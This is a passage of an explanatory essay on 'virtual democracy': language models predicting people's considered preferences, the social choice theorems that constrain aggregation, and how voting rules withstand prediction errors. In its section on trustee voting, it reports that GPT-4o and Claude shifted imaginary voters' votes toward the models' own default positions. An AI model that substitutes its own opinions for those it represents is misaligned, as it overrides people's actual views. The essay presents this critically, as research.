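*Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports more encouraging results from simulating people in two real Twitter networks. The simulations used a Mistral model with information about each user, a memory and the posts the user would have seen. Their errors in predicting individuals' opinions over time were less than half those of the best traditional model, which updates opinions by a fixed numerical rule. The information about real users mattered most. This is evidence that language models can help predict how expressed opinions develop on social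 media, but the study didn't test whether they can predict what the same users would think after a balanced briefing.

### Serving a voter's long-term interests

A designer might ask the model what would be best for the person instead of simulating the person's reflection. Fulay and colleagues compared this trustee approach with a delegate approach, in which the model predicts how the person would vote. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters and tested two versions each of GPT-4o and Claude.

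For the trustee's vote, the model scored the consequences of voting yes and no for each voter. In one version, it gave each option a short-term and a long-term score from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined them:

U = w · short-term score + (1 − w) · long-term score,

where w is the weight on the short term. Suppose the model gives a voter scores of 40 and 80 for a yes vote on a carbon limit, and 70 and 50 for a no vote. With w = 0.8, yes scores 48 and no scores 66, so the trustee votes no. With w = 0.2, yes wins by 72 to 54. The researchers choose w, and the model supplies every other number. The voter has no say in any of them.

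The researchers also asked each model for its default position, with no voter in the prompt. On contested policies, 57 percent of Claude Sonnet's delegate votes agreed with its default, compared with 72 percent of its trustee votes when long-term interests had most of the weight. Agreement rose from 65 to 78 percent for Claude Haiku, from 63 to 83 percent for GPT-4o, and from 62 to 73 percent for GPT-4o mini. Averaged across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent.

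Agreement with the models' defaults rose from 19 to 62 percent among Republican voters and fell from 92 to 86 percent among Democrats. This narrowed the gap between the parties from 73 points to 24.

Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change, because trustee votes on these subjects usually moved towards the expert position. But every model's default already matched that position, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the trustee reasoned its way to the expert view or fell back on the model's default. To find out, researchers would need to test policies on which the model's default is wrong.

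The voters were imaginary, so the experiment couldn't check whether real people would endorse their trustees' votes after thinking about them. Some real Republicans might well come to agree with the models on some policies. But the results give a reason to be suspicious when a model predicts that reflection would move people towards its own opinions, since it could make that prediction without any insight into the people.

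### What a validation would have to measure

To validate a prediction of R(p), researchers need the same person's answers before and after p, and must give the model the same materials as the person. America in One Room's data already link each person's answers before and after deliberation. According to *DeliberationBench*, the Stanford laboratory behind the method has run more than 150 deliberative polls, so there may be much more human data. Models may have learned the published results in training, as they had with Shin-Kori, so the cleanest test would be to record predictions for a new poll before its participants meet.

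A useful score would compare the model with the assumption that nobody changes her mind:

S = 1 − Σ(P − R)² / Σ(E − R)²,

where the sums run over all participants. S is 1 if every prediction is right, 0 if the model does no better than repeating first answers, and negative if it does worse.

The four invented people from the earlier table rated a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 before a group discussion and 4, 5, 6 and 7 afterwards. Using their first answers as predictions gives a total squared error of 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6. A model that adds half a point to everyone's first answer gets the new average exactly right, but its squared error is still 5, so S is only 0.17. A model that predicts 3, 5, 6 and 7 has a squared error of 1 and an S of 0.83, even though its average is slightly too low.

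The study would also need a control group that answers twice without going through p. Someone who happens to give an unusually high answer will tend to give a lower one next time, so a model can get a positive S just by moving extreme answers towards the middle. If it scores equally well in the control group, it may have learned only to predict noise in the answers. Researchers should also check the model's errors separately for each party and income group, to see whether they lean towards the answers the model gives without a persona.

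Showing that a model has simulated the process of reflection requires more than predicting its result. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a briefing alone, discuss it in a group or write down their own arguments, and do the same with the personas based on them. If discussion changes people's views more than writing down arguments does, it should also change the personas' views more. An argument that persuades a particular kind of person should also persuade the matching personas.

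A hospital that only wants to predict the outcome of a conversation its doctors already have doesn't need evidence that a model reproduces the steps of that conversation, as long as the model's predictions of the outcome are accurate. That evidence matters much more for a procedure that nobody has carried out, such as ten years of study and debate. No one can check the outcome of that procedure, so the case for trusting a simulation of it would have to rest on how well the model had reproduced the steps of shorter procedures.

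## What do the theorems of social choice rule out?

Even if a model perfectly predicted what every member of a group would endorse after p, the group would still have to combine those rankings into one decision. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups can do this. Its best-known results are proofs that no method has all the properties people might reasonably want.

### Three considered rankings and no winner

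Suppose a health charity has three board members, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and enough money for one programme. It can treat patients now, prevent new cases over the next few years, or fund research that may take decades to produce results. The members have spent a year reading, visiting clinics and arguing, and no further reflection would change how they rank the three options. A model predicts all three members' rankings correctly.

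| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Treatment | Prevention | Research |
| Ben | Prevention | Research | Treatment |
| Chloe | Research | Treatment | Prevention |

Ana and Chloe prefer treatment to prevention, Ana and Ben prefer prevention to research, and Ben and Chloe prefer research to treatment. Whatever the board picks, two of its three members would rather have something else. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The board has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option head to head.

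None of the three is confused. Chloe thinks research could end the disease. If the charity won't fund research, she would rather help patients who are sure to benefit than pay for bed nets she expects people won't use.

The board could vote on two options and then put the winner up against the third, but then whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the programme. If the board starts with treatment against prevention, research wins in the end. If it starts with prevention against research, treatment wins, and if it starts with research against treatment, prevention wins.

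Cycles are probably uncommon. If each board member were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle, or about 6 percent. Under that assumption, the chance rises with more voters or more options. But List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, calls the prediction of frequent cycles a "knife-edge" result. With three options, the chance can fall towards zero as the electorate grows if some rankings are slightly more likely than others, and several studies have found few cycles in practice. This is less reassuring for a board of three than for a city, because the mathematical result concerns large electorates.

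The same problem can arise when people compare a chatbot's answers to train it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and scores can't form a cycle, so the scores must conflict with at least one majority preference.

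### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. Here, x ≻ᵢ y means that person i prefers x to y, and x ≻ y means that the group does. For simplicity, we assume there are no ties. A rule f takes everyone's rankings (≻₁, …, ≻ₙ), called a profile, and returns the group's ranking ≻. The table lists Arrow's five conditions, using the names from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, and gives a way to avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping each one.

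| Condition | In words | In symbols | An escape that gives it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule copes with any rankings people might have | f returns a result for every profile (≻₁, …, ≻ₙ) | Use majority rule only when people's rankings have a suitable structure |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, never a cycle | If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z | Accept the head-to-head majorities, cycles included, or choose by lottery |
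| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group | If x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then x ≻ y | Follow a fixed ranking, such as one in the charity's founding charter |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y | If each person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, so does f | Use the Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | No one person always gets her way | There is no i such that x ≻ᵢ y guarantees x ≻ y for every pair and profile | Let one person decide |

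Majority rule satisfies all five conditions when there are two options, but no rule does when a finite group of at least two people has three or more options.

The usual proof works by finding decisive groups. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the collective ranking places that option higher. The Pareto condition implies that the group of all individuals is decisive.

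First, a group that wins on one pair when everyone else opposes it is decisive on all pairs. Suppose the group wins on x against y. Let its members rank x above y above z, and let everyone else rank y above both x and z. The collective ranking has x above y because the group wins on that pair, and y above z because everyone agrees, so it has x above z. The people outside the group could have ranked x and z either way, and by independence the collective ranking of x and z depends only on how individuals rank those two. So the group wins on x against z whenever all its members rank x above z. Similar steps extend this to every other pair.

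Second, any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Split the group into two parts and give the first part Ana's ranking, the second Ben's, and everyone outside the group Chloe's. Both parts prefer prevention to research, so the collective ranking puts prevention above research. It must also put either treatment above prevention or prevention above treatment. If treatment is above prevention, it is also above research, and only the first part prefers treatment to research. If prevention is above treatment, only the second part has that preference. In either case, one part has prevailed over everyone else on some pair, so by the first step it is decisive.

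Repeating the second step shrinks the decisive group to one person, who is a dictator. The proof does not depend on where the rankings come from, so it applies equally to hasty answers, considered judgements and a model's predictions.

Each way around the theorems has a drawback. If we give up independence, the choice between two options can depend on how people rank a third. Suppose three people rank treatment first, prevention second and research third, and two people rank prevention first, research second and treatment third. The Borda count, which awards 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, gives prevention 7 points and treatment 6. If the two people swap research and treatment, treatment rises to 8 and wins, though nobody has changed how they rank treatment against prevention. With predicted votes, an error about research could therefore change the choice between the other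 two.

A lottery avoids breaking the board's cycle arbitrarily. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, whose probabilities ensure that no other option or lottery would beat them on average in a majority vote. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, each programme gets a one-in-three chance. That treats the programmes equally, but whichever one is drawn, two members would still prefer the same alternative to it.

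A designer can also violate the Pareto condition by accident. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model that scores answers by adding up weighted features can score the answer everyone preferred below the alternative. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the unanimous comparison may have little influence on the fit.

A designer with perfect predictions may still need a rule that covers every possible profile, even though she knows the actual one. If the actual profile has a Condorcet winner, she can choose that and ignore Arrow's theorem. But if it has a cycle, without a rule she has to decide which majority to overrule after seeing who would benefit, which a rule fixed in advance is supposed to prevent.

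Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want powerful institutions and AI systems to follow the will of humanity. They define that will as everyone's deliberate judgements about all possible futures, and represent it as a matrix with one row for each person. They acknowledge that turning the matrix into a single decision requires an aggregation function, but they take no firm position on which function is right. If the rows contain rankings, Arrow's theorem limits which functions they could choose.

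### Would reflection remove the conflict?

Majorities can be coherent without full agreement. In 1986, the political theorist Jon Elster described the hope that rational discussion would make people agree, so that there would be nothing left to aggregate. More discussion won't make Ana, Ben and Chloe agree, because they have already finished reflecting, and most real groups won't reach full agreement either.

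Preferences are single-peaked if the options fit on a line where each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, if coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between, the line runs from coal to gas to wind. Someone who ranks wind first, gas second and coal third fits this line, as does anyone who likes gas best, but someone who ranks coal first, wind second and gas third doesn't.

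Single-peaked preferences can't produce a majority cycle. Suppose an odd number of people are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line. The middle person's favourite beats any option to its right, because the middle person and everyone whose favourite is the same or further left prefer it, and they form a majority. The same argument works for options to its left, so it beats every other option. The preferences are still single-peaked after that option is removed, so repeating the argument gives a second-placed option, then a third, until the group has a complete ranking.

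The board's rankings aren't single-peaked on any line. With three options, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last, but whichever option goes in the middle, someone on the board ranks it last. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, suggests checking this as an exercise. Suppose Chloe had come to see the choice as between helping people sooner and helping more people later, and so had ranked prevention above treatment. Everyone's preferences would then be single-peaked on the order treatment, prevention, research. The three members would still have different favourites, but prevention would beat each alternative by two votes to one.

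Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, argued that deliberation can promote the conditions under which collective choice is meaningful. Participants might agree on a common dimension, such as cost against pollution, and on where each option lies along it, and then choose their own positions. List calls this agreement about what is in dispute a meta-consensus.

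List, Luskin and colleagues tested this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using nine deliberative polls in which participants ranked three to five options on 13 issues. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings are single-peaked on the same line. If nobody is indifferent between options, this share can't fall below two thirds with three options, or one third with four.

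Across the 13 issues, the average share rose from 51 percent before deliberation to 61 percent afterwards. The size of the change depended heavily on how much public attention each issue had already received.

| Issues | Average change in the share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Seven low-salience issues, such as electricity policy in Texas | +14.1 |
| Three moderate-salience issues, the goals of electricity policy | +11.6 |
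| Three high-salience issues, such as whether Australia should become a republic | −0.6 |

The largest rise, from 52 to 80 percent, was on how towns around New Haven should share property-tax revenue. The options have an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. As an experiment, half the participants in that poll discussed revenue sharing first and half discussed it second. In each half, most or all of the rise came while people were discussing revenue sharing, which is good evidence that the discussion caused the rise.

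Learning also seems to matter. On the ten issues with enough factual questions, the share rose by 14.7 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5.2 among those who knew less. List and colleagues take this as a sign that people weren't only copying the rankings of politicians they trusted. But the researchers didn't assign knowledge at random, so the better-informed participants may have differed in other ways.

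These changes did not result from growing agreement. The researchers measured agreement by squaring the share of people who favoured each option and adding the squares, so unanimity scores 1. The score rose on only four issues and fell by 0.046 on average.

All 13 issues in the study had a Condorcet winner both before and after deliberation, so the study doesn't show deliberation resolving a cycle. But deliberation changed the winner on eight issues. In one Texas poll, for instance, the winner changed from new wind and solar plants to energy conservation. For predicting a group's considered choice, this may matter more than the change in single-peakedness, because even perfect predictions of the initial rankings would have picked the wrong winner on those eight issues.

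Single-peakedness is also a strong assumption for issues with several dimensions. List replies that weaker patterns are enough to prevent majority cycles. For example, no cycle can form if, in every set of three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks last.

Other results suggest that deliberation can't always be relied on. List describes a theorem that treats deliberation as a function from people's rankings before a discussion to their rankings afterwards. The theorem requires the function to work for any starting rankings, leave everyone with a proper ranking, preserve unanimous agreement and not always ignore people's starting views. It also requires people's final ranking of two options to depend only on how the group first ranked those two. With more than two options, the only function that meets these requirements is the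 one in which nobody changes her mind. List thinks the last requirement is too strict, since what someone learns about a third option can reasonably affect her view of the other two.

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated groups whose members hear each other's rankings and move towards them. When members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences rather than remove them. A later paper, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy's *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, found that it matters who speaks first. In large groups, the first speaker's original ranking was the closest to the group's final one, or tied for closest, in 35 to 37 percent of runs, compared with about 8 percent for ordinary members who spoke later. Runs with a stronger pull towards early speakers also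 tended to show larger gains in a property closely related to single-peakedness that allows for ties. So a group can become more coherent because its members followed whoever happened to speak first, though real discussions may go differently because the simulated members exchange only rankings, not reasons.

Language models tend to make people's answers too alike, so their errors can also make a group look more coherent than it is. If a model wrongly gave Chloe the same ranking as Ana, the predicted votes would show a clear majority for treatment and no cycle.

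### Misreporting before the vote

A rule that picks a single winner faces a similar theorem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved, independently, that if at least three options can win and people may have any ranking, every rule that doesn't involve chance either has a dictator or is open to manipulation. In symbols, let g choose the winner from a profile. The rule is open to manipulation if, for some profile, some person i can submit a false ranking ≻ᵢ′ and get a result she prefers:

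g(≻₁, …, ≻ᵢ′, …, ≻ₙ) ≻ᵢ g(≻₁, …, ≻ᵢ, …, ≻ₙ).

Suppose the charity's board votes between treatment and prevention, and then between the winner and research. If everyone votes honestly, research wins, which is Ana's last choice. But if Ana pretends to prefer prevention to treatment, prevention wins both votes and she gets her second choice.

In a virtual democracy, Ana doesn't vote when the board makes its decision. A model predicts her ranking instead, usually from her answers to earlier questions, and she can lie in those answers. If honest answers lead the model to the right ranking, Ana can answer as someone with a different ranking honestly would, and the model will predict that ranking for her. Any manipulation that would work with real votes therefore also works through the training data.

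Accuracy tests wouldn't necessarily catch false answers. If Ana repeats hers two weeks later, she has perfect test-retest consistency, and a model that reproduces them has perfect measured accuracy. A model could use other people's data to flag answers that seem out of character, but it might also correct honest people with unusual views.

Manipulation may still be harder than in an ordinary vote. Ana has to answer before she knows what the options will be or how the others rank them, and a false answer that helps her in one decision could hurt her in many others. That protection is weaker when the same few options keep coming up, or when a campaign group tells thousands of supporters how to answer. Records of past behaviour are harder to fake than survey answers, but people who know a model is learning from their behaviour have a reason to behave differently.

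People still have a motive to misreport when a model predicts R(p) instead of E. If the model uses their stated values and reasons to estimate what they would conclude after p, they can misstate those too.

Single-peaked preferences also avoid this problem. If the group chooses the middle person's favourite, someone whose favourite is to the left of the winner can change the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of it. That would move the winner further from her own favourite, so she has no reason to lie. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that median rules like this one are safe from strategic voting when everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line.

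### How much does each person's preference count?

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. If Ben slightly prefers prevention and Ana desperately wants treatment, it seems odd to count their preferences equally. John Harsanyi, the economist who defined informed preferences, proved a theorem in 1955 that seems to offer a way to include strength of preference.

Suppose people also have preferences between gambles, such as a 50 percent chance of each of two programmes. Suppose each person's preferences follow the standard axioms of expected utility, so that a function uᵢ gives each option a number and the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. Suppose the group's preferences follow the same axioms, with a function W, and that the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is. Harsanyi showed that W must then be a weighted sum:

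W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c,

where c is a constant. If the group also prefers x whenever someone prefers x and nobody prefers the alternative, all the weights can be positive.

The proof is roughly as follows. Because the group is indifferent whenever everyone is, the group's utility W can depend only on the individual utilities. An even chance of x and y gives each person the average of her utilities for x and y, and it must give the group the average of W(x) and W(y). Extending this to all gambles shows that W must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

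The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and people's choices can't determine them either. Suppose Ana's utilities are 10 for treatment, 6 for prevention and 0 for research. This means she is indifferent between prevention for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of treatment and a 40 percent chance of research. Utilities of 20, 12 and 0 describe exactly the same choices. But doubling her numbers can change the total:

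| | Treatment | Prevention | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Chloe | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | **16** | 15 |
| Total with Ana's numbers doubled | **23** | 22 | 15 |
| Total with Chloe's numbers doubled | 16 | 16 | **25** |

Prevention has the highest total on the original numbers, but treatment wins if we double Ana's, and research wins if we double Chloe's. Doubling doesn't change anyone's ranking or any choice they would make between gambles. A model that predicted all these choices perfectly would therefore give us no reason to use one total instead of another. A model that predicted only rankings would give us even less information, because its predictions could be the same whether Ana's utility for prevention was 6 or 1.

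Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 10, as the table does, assumes that the difference between the best and worst programme matters equally to all three people. That is probably false if Ana's daughter has the disease and Ben has only a general interest in public health. Asking people to rate how much they care doesn't solve the problem, because two people who care equally may give different ratings.

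Choosing the weights requires comparing one person's gains with another's. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* describes a sceptical view, dating back to the 1930s, that full comparisons are impossible because any number for a person's utility depends on the units and people may differ in how strongly they feel things. Economists who accepted this view were left with the Pareto criterion, which can't decide between treatment, prevention and research because each is someone's first choice.

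Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with utilities doesn't avoid Arrow's result if nobody can compare utilities between people. He also argued that comparisons can be useful without being exact. We can be sure that the Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned, even if we can't put a number on either. In the table, prevention wins as long as the largest weight is less than 10 percent above the smallest. That leaves little room for error, but a very rough comparison would be enough in less evenly balanced cases.

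The same gap appears when people train AI systems by comparing pairs of answers. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. A does more good overall if they all care equally, but B does if the 40 care three times as much. The comparisons are the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues describe ways to collect better evidence, such as asking each person for two comparisons instead of one or recording how long people take to answer.

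These methods still need an assumption that links people's behaviour to how much they care. A common one is that, as the stakes rise, everyone's answers become more consistent at the same rate. The comparison between people then comes from this assumption, not from the data. Someone who always gives the same answer counts as caring more than someone who wavers, even though she may just be more careful.

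### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects even to the Pareto condition, which seems the safest of Arrow's requirements because it applies only when everyone agrees. He argues that the condition treats all agreement alike, whether or not people share the same reasons. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

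Suppose winning is worth 10 to either side, losing is worth −15, and peace is worth 0. Each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of victory, so each expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 from war and prefers it to peace. Under the Pareto condition, war therefore ranks above peace. But one side must lose, so their combined payoff from war will be 10 − 15 = −5, whatever the true odds are.

Shared information would end this agreement. If both sides accepted that the first had a 50 percent chance, each would expect −2.5 and prefer peace. A side wants war only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60 percent, so two sides with the same beliefs can't both want war.

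Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree on the probabilities. Mongin proved in 1995 that when they don't, a group generally can't respect every unanimous preference between gambles and also have coherent beliefs and values of its own.

Agreement for different reasons isn't always spurious. Suppose Ana supports a vaccination campaign because it will save lives, and Ben supports it because it will save the health service money. Both can be right, so full information might strengthen their agreement. It would be different if they both supported a drug trial, Ana because she was sure the drug worked, and Ben because he was sure it would fail and wanted to end a charity's interest in it. The trial might be a good way to settle their disagreement, but their support for it is little evidence of whether they would agree on what to do afterwards.

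The design of p therefore affects how much unanimity means. If everyone studies the same evidence and their beliefs converge, any agreement that remains doesn't rest on incompatible predictions. A procedure that gives each person a separate briefing, or lets a model choose different facts for each digital twin, could create agreement that would disappear if people shared what they had been told. Even a common briefing may not make their beliefs converge, because people can interpret the same evidence differently.

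A model that predicts only rankings can't distinguish these cases. To find out whether an agreement is spurious, researchers would also need to predict what each person would believe after p. They could then check whether those beliefs can all be true, and whether people would still agree if they shared the same beliefs. Separating beliefs from choices creates another problem, because majority views on connected claims can contradict each other.

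### What better prediction can and cannot fix

| Problem | What perfect predictions of R(p) would offer | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Majority cycles | Early warning of a cycle and the size of each majority | Which majority to overrule |
| Arrow's theorem | Evidence on whether the group's considered preferences are single-peaked | Which condition to give up when they aren't |
| Strategic voting | A decision without anyone casting a vote | The motive to give false answers to the model beforehand |
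| Weighing people's interests | Each person's choices, including choices between gambles | How much one person's gain counts against another's loss |
| Spurious unanimity | A check on the facts behind an agreement, if the model also predicts beliefs | What to do if people's beliefs still conflict after p |

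## Which voting rule suits predicted votes?

No voting rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions, so any designer has to decide which to give up. The designer of a virtual democracy also has to allow for prediction errors, because the votes come from models of individual people and some are wrong. The voting rule influences how much those errors affect the result.

### Averaging the views of 1.3 million people

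The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. Each question offers two outcomes that kill different people or animals, and visitors choose the one they find less bad. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of these choices from 1,303,778 people to build a system that can pick an outcome in new cases. They did this in four steps:

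1. They collected the comparisons and described each outcome with 23 numbers. These cover how many victims there are of each type, such as male athletes, female doctors and dogs, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.
2. For each visitor, they estimated how much weight she gives each number. Suppose her weights are −1 for each person killed and −0.3 for each dog. Killing two people then scores −2, and killing one person and two dogs scores −1.6. Because the model adds random noise to both scores, it gives her a 66 percent chance of choosing the second outcome.
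3. They averaged everyone's weights to get a single set.
4. In a new case, the system picks the outcome with the highest score under the average weights.

Averaging saves time, which matters because a car can't run a million models in an emergency. It also makes the choice of voting rule almost irrelevant, but only because step 3 has already combined people's views. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that if we count rankings generated by the averaged model as votes, the Borda count, plurality voting and many other common rules all choose the outcome with the highest score.

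The researchers compared the system's choices with the Borda winners among rankings sampled from the individual models, because nobody knows how 1.3 million people would vote on a new case. The two matched in 98.2 percent of test cases with two outcomes and 95.1 percent of those with ten. This suggests that averaging loses little in typical cases, but it doesn't show that the individual models are accurate, and they were built from only about 14 comparisons per person. For simulated voters whose true weights were known, models built from 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner 84.3 percent of the time, and models built from 100 did so 92.4 percent of the time.

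Noothigattu and colleagues also acknowledge that visitors may have been poorly informed or have answered too quickly, so the system is at best a predictor of E. They believe combining the models cancels out much of the resulting noise.

### Food donations and kidneys

A smaller system keeps the individual models separate. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, carry each food donation to one of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had the people affected build models that vote on which organisation gets each donation.

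*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) reuses the models of 18 participants, who included donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. In each comparison, participants saw the type of donation and seven facts about each of two possible recipients:

- the travel time from the donor
- the size of the organisation
- access to food in its neighbourhood
- the neighbourhood's median income
- its poverty rate
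- the number of weeks since the organisation's last donation
- how many donations it had received in the past three months

Many participants answered about 100 such questions, and their models predicted comparisons with roughly 90 percent accuracy. When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the organisations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The participants decided how much weight each group of stakeholders should have.

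*WeBuildAI* also reports that participants, when asked about the process, felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. According to the paper, the process also made the algorithm's results and procedures fairer and exposed inconsistencies in the nonprofit's own decisions. These are good reasons to involve people in building such a system. But someone can feel well represented by a model that would vote differently from her on an unusual donation, so the predictions need checking even when participants are confident in the models.

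Kidney exchange is a third example, though it involves no voting. An exchange matches patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them, so that they can swap donors. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a study by Freedman and co-authors, who asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient. The researchers gave each type a weight based on how often the workers preferred it. When several sets of matches would help the same number of patients, their system picks the set with the highest total weight.

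Noothigattu and colleagues point out a problem with adding up these weights. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time, the weights might be 9 and 1, but that doesn't mean saving the young patient is nine times as valuable. If a third type of patient has a weight of 3, the system would save one young and two old patients (9 + 1 + 1 = 11) rather than three patients of the third type (9). Nobody in the study said they preferred this, because participants compared patients only in pairs.

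### When random errors reverse a majority

Suppose 100 people vote between A and B, and 51 of them prefer A. A model predicts each vote with 95 percent accuracy, and its errors are independent, so being wrong about one person makes it no more likely to be wrong about another. On average, it will predict

51 × 0.95 + 49 × 0.05 = 50.9

votes for A, which is almost exactly right. But the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2 votes, which is more than A's lead. Adding up the possible combinations of errors, the predicted majority is for B 25 percent of the time, and there is a tie another 17 percent of the time.

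The Borda count can't help here, because with only two options it is the same as majority voting. More voters would help a great deal. If 5,100 of 10,000 people prefer A, the model still predicts 50.9 percent support on average, but its errors cancel out so well that B gets a majority less than once in 10,000 tries.

With three or more options, the choice of rule starts to matter. Kahng, Lee and colleagues, in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, looked for rules that are robust, meaning that their results on predicted rankings are likely to match their results on people's true rankings. They assumed that each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of the person's true one, following a standard formula called the Mallows model:

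Pr(predicted ranking) ∝ φ^d,

where d is the number of pairs of options that the prediction puts in the wrong order, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. If φ is 1/9, for example, the model orders two neighbouring options correctly 90 percent of the time. In a ranking of three options, it orders the top and bottom ones correctly 98 percent of the time. Errors between close options are common, and errors between distant ones are rare.

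### Why the Borda count is robust

Suppose 520 of 1,000 people rank the options A, B, C, and the other 480 rank them B, C, A. The table shows the true votes and the average predicted votes when φ is 1/9 and errors are independent.

| | True votes | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A to B | 520 | 478 |
| People who prefer A to C | 520 | 557 |
| People who prefer B to C | 1,000 | 900 |
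| Borda score of A | 1,040 | 1,035 |
| Borda score of B | 1,480 | 1,422 |
| Borda score of C | 480 | 543 |

A beats both other options in the true votes, but B beats A in the predicted ones. The 520 people who prefer A to B rank the two options next to each other, so the model gets about 52 of these people wrong. The other 480 rank A and B at opposite ends, so the model gets only about 10 of them wrong. Errors are independent between people, but most of the errors favour B. Adding more voters with the same two rankings therefore makes the wrong result more certain.

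A pairwise-majority-consistent rule must return the majority ranking when one exists, so its result would change from A, B, C to B, A, C. Kahng and colleagues used the same kind of example to prove that no rule in this large family is robust. For any amount of noise in their model and any number of options above two, some sets of true rankings have large majorities that the predictions will probably reverse if there are enough voters.

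The Borda count ranks the options B, A, C on both sets of votes. Swapping two neighbours changes each option's score by only one point, and large changes are rare. Kahng and colleagues proved that, if the average scores of two options differ by at least 2s, the Borda count puts them in the right order with probability at least

1 − εⁿ, provided that s ≥ Tκ log κ.

Here n is the number of voters, ε can be any positive number, and κ is how far down the list an option must be for the model to compare it with the top option at its measured accuracy. T depends only on that accuracy and on ε. The chance of a mistake therefore falls exponentially with the number of voters, as long as the difference in scores is large enough.

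The researchers also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. The Borda count made no mistakes when φ was 0.3 or less. With more noise it sometimes made mistakes, but these quickly became rarer as the difference between the options' true scores grew. The simulations drew errors from the same Mallows model as the theorem, so they test whether the result holds for realistic numbers of voters but can't show whether real errors fit the model.

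This definition of robustness compares each rule only with itself. In the example above, the Borda count consistently picks B, but a majority prefer A to B. Someone who thinks the majority should win would object to the Borda count even if the predictions were perfect. A rule that ignored everyone's votes and sent all donations to the nearest pantry would be perfectly robust. Robustness is a good reason to choose one rule over another when both would be acceptable with real votes, but it doesn't make a rule acceptable.

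Kahng and colleagues think similar results should hold for other rules that give fewer points for each lower place. They prefer the Borda count partly because it is easy to explain. In the food-donation system, staff can click on a recommended organisation to see its average position in each group's predicted rankings and any facts that make it stand out.

### When the errors lean one way

The proof for the Borda count multiplies the voters' error probabilities together, which is valid only if the errors are independent. They may not be if one language model predicts everyone's votes. For example, the digital twins in Toubia and co-authors' experiments nearly all accepted a vaccine that many real participants refused. Errors like these don't cancel out, because they are nearly all in the same direction.

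Suppose again that 5,100 of 10,000 people prefer A, but this time the model predicts every B supporter correctly and is wrong about 5 percent of A supporters. Its overall accuracy rises to 97.45 percent, but it predicts only 4,845 votes for A, so B wins. This almost never happened in the earlier case, where the errors were independent.

The Borda count has the same problem. Suppose the model places one food pantry six positions too low in every stakeholder's ranking, perhaps because it associates the pantry's neighbourhood with crime. The pantry's average score falls by six points however many voters there are, so it loses if its true lead over the next pantry was five points.

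Errors can also be shared across voters without always favoring the same side. Suppose a model misreads 5 percent of questions and gets everyone's vote backwards on those, and makes no other errors. It reverses a 51–49 vote only 5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for independent errors. But it also reverses a 90–10 vote 5 percent of the time, which independent errors would practically never do. So a large majority in the predictions is reassuring only if the errors are mostly independent.

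Models built separately for each person can still make the same error. If none of the food-donation models include whether an organisation has a refrigerator, they may all rank a pantry without one too high for a delivery of milk.

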